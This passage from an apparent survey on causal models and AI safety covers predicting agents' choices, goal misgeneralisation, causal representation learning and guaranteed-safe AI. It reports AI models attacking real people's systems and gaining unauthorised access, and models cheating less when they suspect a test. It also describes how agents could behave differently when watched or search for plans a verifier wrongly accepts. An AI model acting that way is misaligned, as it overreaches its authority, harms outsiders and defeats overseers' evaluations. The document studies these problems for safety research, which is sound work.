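|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
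| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happened in training, so an AI with either model is grounded and prefers treatment 1 there. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the second drug would change. With model A, the AI expects success rates of 80% from treatment 1 and 20% from treatment 0, so it continues to choose treatment 1. With model B, it expects 40% from treatment 1 and 80% from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0.

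Knowing the truth about the patients does not help the observer predict the AI's choice. If model A is correct, an AI with model B will still choose treatment 0, and only 20% of its patients will do well. The bounds on a predictor's risk in earlier sections reflected uncertainty about the world, but here the observer is uncertain about the agent's beliefs.

### How far do the records limit the choice?

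The simplest version of the result concerns an agent without inputs and an intervention that sets $Z$ to $z$. As in the coin example with a hidden cause, the intervention changes nothing in cases where $Z$ already equals $z$, and the agent may believe anything about the rest. Its expected utility from decision $d$ is therefore lowest, at $P_d(z, Y=1)$, if it believes that $d$ would fail in all of them. It is highest, at $P_d(z, Y=1) + 1 - P_d(z)$, if it believes that $d$ would always succeed. Subtracting the highest value for $d_0$ from the lowest for $d_1$ gives

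$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge P_{d_1}(z, Y=1) + P_{d_0}(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

In the medical example, this is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, which is the gap in model B. Exchanging the treatments gives $0 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. The gap in favour of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The result is different if $Z = 1$ was common in training. Suppose that 90% of patients had $Z = 1$, and that among them treatment 1 helped 80% and treatment 0 helped 30%. Then

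$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.35,$$

so every grounded agent will choose treatment 1. The agent may believe anything about the remaining 10% of patients, but they are too few to change its decision.

The observer can also rule out nothing if $Z$ equalled $z$ in half the training cases or fewer under each decision, however different the two decisions' results were. The first two terms of the formula then cannot add up to more than 1. In the original example, $Z = 1$ in only 40% of cases, so no outcomes could have made the AI predictable. If $z$ never occurred in training, the bound is −1, which holds whatever the records show.

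Theorem 1 in the paper covers agents with inputs. For each decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of training cases with inputs $c$ and $Z = z$, let $u_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $r_d$ be the share of all cases in which $Z$ had some other value. An observer can rule out decision $d^*$ for an agent that sees $c$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{q_d + r_d} > \frac{q_{d^*}\,u_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}.$$

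For strong predictability, a single decision $d$ must satisfy this condition against every alternative. "Only if" means that whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct an internal model that fits the records and makes $d^*$ the best choice.

Prediction can be harder when the agent observes inputs. Suppose a tenth of the patients are over 80, the AI sees whether each patient is over 80, and the other figures are the same in both age groups. For patients over 80, the left-hand side is about 0.38 and the right-hand side is about 0.67, so the observer can no longer rule out treatment 0. This is because the theorem allows for an agent that believes blood pressure affects whether a patient is over 80. If the observer can exclude that belief, the simple formula applies to the older patients alone, and the gap is again at least 0.35.

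### Shifts that nobody has specified

A hospital may tell an AI that patients' blood pressure differs from that in the training data without being able to say how. By Theorem 3, the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the records contain.

To see why, suppose the agent assumes that everyone's blood pressure will be the opposite of what it would have been in training. The records show how each patient did at one value of $Z$ but not at the other. The agent could believe that at the other value, treatment 1 always fails and treatment 0 always works, or the reverse. Both beliefs remain possible even if $Z = 1$ in 90% of training cases, because the agent assumes that none of those patients will still have $Z = 1$.

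More information can narrow the range again, provided that the agent has it too. One kind is a sample of inputs from the target. Let $P_\sigma(z)$ be the share of target cases with $Z = z$. If $Z$ is the agent's only input, then for those cases

$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge 1 - \frac{2 - P_{d_1}(z, Y=1) - P_{d_0}(z, Y=0)}{P_\sigma(z)}.$$

Bellot and colleagues apply this to an older population in which 90% of patients have $Z = 1$. The bounds are about −0.56 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse, so both treatments remain possible. In the version where $Z = 1$ was already common in training, the bound is 0.28, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0. The formula can be too cautious, so an agent may be predictable even when the bound is negative.

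Records from several training environments can also help. Suppose the target fixes both blood pressure and diet. In training, each had the required value in 70% of cases, independently of the other, so both did in only 49%. Among those patients, treatment 1 helped 80% and treatment 0 helped 20%. The bound is $0.49 \times 0.8 + 0.49 \times 0.8 - 1 = -0.22$. Now suppose the agent is also grounded in a hospital that gave every patient the required diet, where 70% had the required blood pressure and each treatment worked as well as in training. The bound from that hospital is 0.12, which is positive, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such an environment never makes the bound worse.

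Causal structure can narrow the range further. In the original medical example, suppose the agent believes that blood pressure and the patient's outcome have no hidden common cause. It will then expect patients with $Z$ set to 1 to do as well as those who already had $Z = 1$. Treatment 1 helped all of those patients and treatment 0 helped half, so the gap is exactly 0.5 and the agent will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker assumption, that hidden common causes are absent among patients with the same value of another recorded variable. This narrows the range but does not reduce it to a single number, because the agent may believe that the intervention also changes the other variable.

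### Fairness and harm

People may also want to know whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define fairness and harm using counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances.

The *counterfactual fairness gap* for people in group $z_0$ is the utility the agent believes its decision would have produced had they belonged to group $z_1$, minus the utility it expects for them as they are. By Theorem 5, the records only show that this gap lies between $-\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z_0, c]$ and $1 - \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z_0, c]$. If a decision benefits 60% of people in group $z_0$, the gap can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always contains zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour can never show that an agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

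A second definition compares the average outcome if everyone belonged to one group with the average outcome if everyone belonged to the other, holding the agent's other inputs fixed. The values of this gap that are consistent with the records also span a range that always contains zero and is at least 1 wide, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether this gap is zero either.

The result for harm is more useful. A decision harms a person if that person would have done well under a default decision $d_0$ but does badly under the chosen decision $d$. The printed Theorem 6 uses the success rate of $d$ where its proof requires the failure rate. With that corrected, the share of people whom the agent believes it harms satisfies

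$$\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_{P_{d_0}}[Y \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid c]\} \le \text{harm} \le \min\{\mathbb{E}_{P_{d_0}}[Y \mid c],\ 1 - \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid c]\}.$$

If 90% of patients recover with a new treatment and 80% with the default, the new treatment harms at most 10% of patients, since only 10% fail to recover with it. The printed version would give a share harmed of between 70% and 80%.

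### Agents with errors

Real agents have imperfect beliefs and make imperfect choices. Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect beliefs by assuming that $\hat P_d$ is only close to $P_d$. In the medical example, they let the two differ by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, so the probability of any event can be off by at most 0.1. They sampled distributions at random and found bounds of −0.55 and −0.88. These are slightly above the true minimums of −0.6 and −0.9, because random samples rarely hit the extreme case. In the example where $Z = 1$ was common, the same error reduces the bound from 0.35 to 0.15, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0.

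To allow for imperfect choices, they assume that the agent reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than some amount $\lambda$. The observer then needs a bound above $\lambda$ instead of above zero, so the bound of 0.15 is enough for any $\lambda$ below 0.15.

### Agents that pursue a proxy

An agent may also have learned to pursue a *proxy*, a goal $Y^*$ that went together with $Y$ in training. If the observer knows nothing about the relation between the two, no prediction is possible. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that usually regards a patient as healthy when the official measure $Y$ does, so that $P_d(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 1, z) \ge \alpha$. Then

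$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge \alpha\,P_{d_1}(z, Y=1) - 1.$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$, the bounds in the medical example are −0.64 and −0.82. But this bound can never be above zero, even for $\alpha = 1$, so it never rules out a decision. It leaves open the possibility that the AI regards every patient as healthy, including those with $Y = 0$. An observer also needs a limit on that error. Suppose that the AI regards at most a fraction $\beta$ of patients with $Y = 0$ as healthy. The same reasoning then gives

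$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge \alpha\,P_{d_1}(z, Y=1) + (1 - \beta)\,P_{d_0}(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

If $Z = 1$ in 90% of training cases, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.22. The observer doesn't need to know how $Y$ and $Y^*$ are related in the target, because the bound is calculated using the worst possible outcome for every case that the intervention changes.

Researchers have observed agents that seem to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates many varied levels to encourage generalisation. In one game, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its ability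 to play. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

The new coin positions never occurred in training, so the theorem's bound is −1, and an observer cannot tell from a perfect training record which of the two goals the agent has. More varied training levels reduced the problem and can also help an observer, even if the coin is in a new place in far fewer than half of them. The designers place the coin at random, so its position has no hidden common cause with the reward. If the agent's internal model includes this fact, an observer can use its choices in those few levels to predict what it will do when the coin is in a new place in every level.

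*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it matters whether an agent fails through incompetence or through a wrong goal. An agent that plans badly will probably do better if it learns a more accurate model of its environment. The same improvement could make an agent with a wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal. Grounding likewise makes an agent's beliefs accurate without correcting its goal.

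Later work looked for training methods that remove proxies. Suppose only one training level in a thousand has the coin away from the end. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, which is easily within the error of ordinary training, but its regret on that level is large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proved that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned proxies. Methods that search for high-regret levels did better, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes. No such method can help if the proxy and the goal favour the same behaviour on every available level.

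### What the theory assumes about the agent

All these bounds assume that an agent's choices follow from one consistent model and one utility. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic for every system. For example, developers may train an AI never to take certain harmful actions, however high their expected utility, and such a rule changes what an observer can predict. The SCMs also exclude feedback loops, and the formulas assume unlimited data.

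The observer also needs records of every possible decision, and these can be hard to get. A well-trained agent may always choose the same treatment, in which case its records contain no results for the other one. The observer would have to take those results from earlier exploration or from a separate experiment.

The formulas use only what happened after each decision, not how often the agent chose it. Two agents grounded in the same environment therefore get the same bounds, even if one is a language model and the other is a long table of rules. Once the observer knows the probabilities, watching the agent for longer in the same environment does not narrow the bounds. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will support the case for designing and inferring agents' world models, which would give an observer information that behaviour does not provide.

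One could also ask a language model what it would do. Bellot and colleagues did not use such answers, because a system's actions might not match them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear mismatch. The paper examines an incident during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who were not part of the test. In simulated repetitions of the incident, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

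### Models that suspect a test

Before a company releases an AI model, testers use tests to predict how it will behave in deployment. Every test differs from deployment at least in being a test. If the model can tell, this difference is a variable that may affect its choices. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

Suppose a model takes its situation to be real in only 5% of test episodes, while the target environment sets this variable to "real" in every episode. Each of the first two terms in the simple formula is then at most 0.05. Even if the safe action always succeeded and the unsafe one always failed in those episodes, the bound on the preference gap would be −0.9. The other 95% of episodes don't improve this bound unless the observer can assume that the model ignores whether its situation seems real.

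Recent models pay attention to whether they are being evaluated or monitored. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

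A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of its models' internal activity. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

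An experiment can measure this by changing what the model is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
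|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model responded strongly to the line and the older one hardly at all. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its 34% figure is not an estimate for deployment, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line. But the experiment does show that a good test result can be misleading. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built test environments, but it cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws.

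Two explanations can therefore fit the same good behaviour in tests, much as two internal models fitted the same medical records. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the incident. The two explanations were better training and awareness of being evaluated. If training is the reason, the improvement should continue in deployment, but if awareness is the reason, it may not. AISI had faced the same problem with two earlier Anthropic models. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

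A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that believed the testers would have had false beliefs about the effects of its own actions, so the grounding assumption would have failed in that environment.

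Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise, though this gets more difficult as models get better at noticing small signs of a test. A model that receives the same inputs in a test as in deployment has no way to behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models sabotage research and whether they can tell a test from deployment.

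Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. A model that attacks real people because it wrongly believes they are simulated could make the same mistake in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for this belief, as did models from other companies. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

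## Can a reliable causal model be built for images, text and the open world?

The causal guarantees in earlier sections start from named variables, such as exposure, severity and blood pressure. Most learned systems instead receive pixels or tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read). Someone has to find the variables that produced these inputs before drawing a causal graph.

*Causal representation learning* is the task of recovering those variables, and the graph that connects them, from raw inputs. The usual model is $X = f(Z)$, where $Z$ contains the hidden causal variables, $X$ is the observed input and $f$ is an unknown *mixing function*. In a photograph of a robot arm, $Z$ could be the angles of the joints, and $f$ would describe how the arm looks to the camera. This goal is more ambitious than that of IRM, which is only to find features that predict one label stably.

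### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose each image shows a disc whose size $Z_1$ and brightness $Z_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution on a suitable scale. Now define

$$A = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad B = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are also independent standard normal variables, and they determine the image just as well, so a learner that sees only images cannot tell which pair to use. The choice matters when somebody turns up the brightness, because that changes one variable in the first pair and both in the second.

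In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a density has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. Recovering the original variables therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify good models without labels.

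Causal links between the hidden variables create another ambiguity. In the earlier medical example, severity equals exposure plus noise $N_Y$. A scan that depends on exposure and severity is therefore also a function of exposure and $N_Y$. These two are independent, so a learner could describe the same scans without any causal arrow. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that the causal variables differ from such alternatives in being the ones people intervene on.

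### What interventions add

An intervention is *perfect* if it removes all influence from a variable's usual causes, and *imperfect* otherwise. Suppose a second set of images comes from a perfect intervention that raises the variance of the disc's size to 4 and leaves brightness alone. $A$ and $B$ then each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. A learning method that assumes the intervention was perfect and had a single target can now reject $A$ and $B$, because such an intervention on one of two independent variables would have left them independent.

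Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It has five premises:

- The input is $X = f(Z)$, where $f$ is a smooth embedding, so different values of $Z$ never give the same input.
- $Z$ follows a linear SCM with independent Gaussian noise and no cycles.
- The learner has the exact distribution of $X$ without interventions and under each of several interventions, and knows which distribution is the one without.
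- Each intervention is perfect and changes the equation of exactly one hidden variable. The learner need not know which one.
- Every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention.

Now take any other model that meets these premises and produces the same distributions of $X$. It has the same number of hidden variables, and in every environment its variables $\tilde Z$ have the same distribution as

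$$P \Lambda Z,$$

where $\Lambda$ multiplies each variable by a nonzero number and $P$ puts the variables in a different order. The causal graph is the same apart from the labels on its variables.

So the order, scale and sign of the variables remain ambiguous. A learner could recover severity perfectly without anyone knowing which of its variables is severity, or whether high values mean that a patient is very ill or nearly well. Writing a rule about severity would still require a few labelled images.

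The premises are also hard to relax. With imperfect interventions, Buchholz and colleagues can in general recover only which variables influence which, directly or indirectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth mechanisms, but their theorem for more than two variables requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. With 20 hidden variables, that means 40 environments, and the learner has to know which two intervene on the same variable.

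*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves a guarantee that requires far fewer environments. The number grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, each intervention may change several variables, and the guarantee holds for finite samples. But the theorem is about recovering a mixing matrix, so it assumes that the inputs are weighted sums of the hidden variables, which is rarely true of pixels.

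### Tests with cameras

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a real optical device, a tunnel containing a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The three light levels and two filter angles serve as the hidden variables. To test the method of Buchholz and colleagues, Gamella's team drew these settings from a linear causal model, intervened on one at a time and collected 60,000 images. They repeated the test with images from a noise-free simulator.

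The average correlation between each true setting and its recovered counterpart was 0.89 on the simulated images but 0.29 on the real ones, where five runs produced very different causal graphs. A network trained with labels could recover the settings from the real images, so those images did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues suspect that noise from the lamp and the camera caused the failure. The theorem can be extended to noise that is simply added to the image, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated.

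The other two methods also failed to recover all the settings, and they did about as badly on simulated images, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. The test was easier than most real problems in one respect, because the researchers chose the causal structure. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether hidden variables in nature follow a linear model.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic computer-generated scenes whose true variables are known. The next table gives averages over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and refracted light.

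| Method | Correlation with the true variables, one by one | Share of their variance that the whole representation explains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The disc example shows how the second column can be high when the first is low. Together, $A$ and $B$ contain all the information about size and brightness, but each has a correlation of only 0.71 with either variable. Three of the four unlabelled methods likewise captured most of the information without separating the variables. The data did not meet all the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change, for example, needs more environments than the four available, and it did better when Chen and colleagues generated enough.

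One response is to aim only to recover a group of variables, without separating its members, as Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) do in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*. Their theorem allows imperfect interventions with several targets. It requires that the group contain all the direct causes of its members, and that the interventions together change the data in enough different ways.

The approach was tested on a simulated robot arm with six joints, and the lighting, background and camera positions never changed. When the data met the usual strict assumptions, the method was about as accurate as a network trained on 6,500 labelled poses, although the method used labels only afterwards, to set the scale of each variable. Its squared errors were 7 to 31 times as large as those of a network trained with labels for the whole dataset. On continuous video, where the assumptions failed, the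 recovered group of variables explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the causal part of the training.

For text, the required data is hard even to specify. Nobody has a collection of documents in which each hidden cause of what people write has been changed separately. Researchers can intervene inside a language model, but that shows how the model works, which may differ from how the world works. Many use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an interpretable set of features need not be unique or identifiable.

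### Causal foundation models

A *causal foundation model* starts from a table with named columns, so it does not have to find the variables. It is a network that learns from many artificial problems how to estimate causal effects, and then answers questions about a new dataset without further training. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the pretraining:

1. Draw a random SCM from a large, varied collection, the *prior*.
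2. Use it to generate a table of records without interventions.
3. Intervene in the SCM to find the true effect of a treatment.
4. Adjust the network so that, after reading the table, it gives the true answer a higher probability.

Stith and colleagues compared three such models with conventional methods on data based on a study of job training. The best, CausalPFN, estimated effects on individuals about as accurately as the best conventional method, and took 18 seconds instead of half an hour. CausalPFN's error for the average effect was 17% in one version of the data and 24% in the other. The other two models missed about 90% of the average effect. The benchmark's designers simulated the outcomes without hidden confounding, and CausalPFN's prior also assumes there is none.

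When the data cannot settle a question, the network's answer depends on the prior. Suppose half the SCMs in the prior that fit the data on the two coins, which agree 90% of the time, have $X$ causing $Y$ and the other half have $Y$ causing $X$. A perfectly trained network then gives equal weight to 0.9 and 0.5 as the probability that $Y = 1$ after somebody sets $X$ to 1. Its average answer is 0.7, which is wrong in both cases, and more data would not change it. If 90% of those SCMs have $X$ causing $Y$, the average is 0.86. Stith and colleagues cite a theorem that CausalPFN's average answer approaches the truth as the dataset grows if and only if the SCMs in the prior that fit the same data agree on the effect.

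A mechanism unlike any in the prior can be worse, because the network may give no warning. In the earlier hospital example, survival was 42 percentage points higher among treated patients, although the drug lowered survival on average. If the table listed only treatment and survival, a network pretrained only on SCMs without hidden confounders would attribute the 42-point difference to the drug, and more records would make it more confident. Its error bars reflect uncertainty about which SCM in the prior produced the data, but not the possibility that none of them did.

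*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) offers a correction that makes estimates of the average effect agree with a standard statistical estimator on large datasets. This removes a bias from the prior, but the standard estimator also assumes no hidden confounding. Other recent models give a range of possible effects when the data do not determine a single value, which is safer if the prior includes the right kinds of confounding. Stith and colleagues knew of no published research on the quality of these priors.

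### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an explicit model of the world to prove that an AI system is safe. The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The world model is written down in advance, rather than inferred from an agent's choices, so people can inspect it.

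Consider an AI system that controls a drug pump. Let $z_t$ be the level of the drug in a patient's blood after $t$ hours, $u_t$ the next dose and $w_t$ unexplained variation between −1 and 1. The world model is

$$z_{t+1} = 0.5\,z_t + u_t + w_t,$$

the specification is that the level never exceeds 10, and the system never gives a dose above 4. If the level is at most 10 now, then an hour later it is at most $5 + 4 + 1 = 10$. A patient who starts below 10 therefore stays at or below 10, however the AI chooses its doses within the limit. The proof works even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands.

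The proof depends on the assumption that patients retain half the drug after an hour. If a patient with failing kidneys retains 80%, a constant dose of 4 drives the level towards 20. The proof is still valid, but the model is wrong for this patient.

The specification can also fail to express what people want. For example, the pump would satisfy it by never giving any drug. Levine describes a similar gap, where a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

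### Scientist AI

In the pump example, people chose one model, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that keeps many. This *Scientist AI* would generate theories to explain its data, weigh them by how well they fit, and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals and take no actions. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

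Averaging over theories can hide a danger. Suppose one theory has a probability of 95% and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a probability of 5% and implies a 40% risk. The average risk is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk implied by any theory that is still plausible, here 40%, and block the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives guarantees for guardrails of this kind.

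The main idea is simple. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If the system updates by Bayes' rule, then

$$P(\text{the true theory's probability ever falls below } \delta\pi) \le \delta.$$

This holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's current probability never rises. With $\pi = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the true theory's probability has at least a 95% chance of always staying at or above 0.0005. If it does, a guardrail that checks every theory at or above that level would never underestimate the risk.

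But the guarantee holds only if the true theory, or one that gives the same predictions, was on the list from the start. Otherwise, $\pi$ is zero and the inequality provides no guarantee. The calculation also has to be exact. No computer can evaluate every theory of a complicated world, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to approximate the result, much as causal foundation models do. More computing power can improve the approximation but cannot add a theory the system is unable to express.

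### Can anyone validate a model of an open world?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. On this view, the most serious threats from AI involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of starting conditions, which are often unavailable.

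Testing cannot easily close this gap. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses a disaster in fewer than one decision in a million requires about three million random test decisions without a miss. Even that result may not hold in an open setting, because people respond to the system, as households responded to policy in Lucas's example, and somebody may introduce a drug that the model has no variable for.

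A capable agent makes the problem harder by searching for plans that the verifier will accept. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible plans are both harmful and highly rewarding, and that an error in the world model leads the verifier to accept one of them. An agent that picks the accepted plan with the highest reward might pick the harmful one every time, while a random choice among the accepted plans would almost never select it.

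Supporters of these proposals have three main replies, all of which work to some extent for the pump.

**One option is to use a conservative set of models.** If the proof must hold for any patient who retains between 50% and 80% of the drug each hour, the largest safe dose is 1. That dose is safe for the patient with failing kidneys, but the drug level in an ordinary patient settles around 2 instead of 8, which may be too low to work. If the set includes patients who clear none of the drug, no regular dose is safe. A set wide enough to cover everything that might happen in an open world could rule out every useful action.

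One reply is to start with narrow uses, where engineers can measure how the system behaves, such as how patients clear a drug or how an electricity grid responds to a change in demand. The mismatch between the model and the system can be smaller still for computer programs, because the programming language has an exact definition. Starting this way means giving up the claim to cover open settings, at least for now.

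The pump can monitor the model in use by comparing each measured level with the highest level the model allows, and stopping if the measurement is higher. Suppose the patient with failing kidneys starts at zero, receives 4 units an hour and shows no unexplained variation. The level after the second dose is 7.2, but the model allows at most 7, so the pump stops in time. Suppose instead that an ordinary patient has a steady level of 8 and takes a new drug that raises retention to 80%. The next reading is 10.4, so the alarm comes only after the level has passed the limit. Monitoring therefore works best when harm builds slowly and somebody can still reverse it.

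Both proposals have led to research programmes. The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and which set out to build safeguards for specific uses, such as running an electricity grid. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, which the original paper presents as a research plan.

Neither programme can rely on current causal representation learning for a world model, because even a simulated arm with six joints is difficult for it. Dalrymple and colleagues instead expect AI systems to help write world models that human experts can audit. A pharmacologist could check the pump's single equation against blood samples from a few hundred patients, but no comparable check exists for a model of how a whole society would respond to an AI system's actions.
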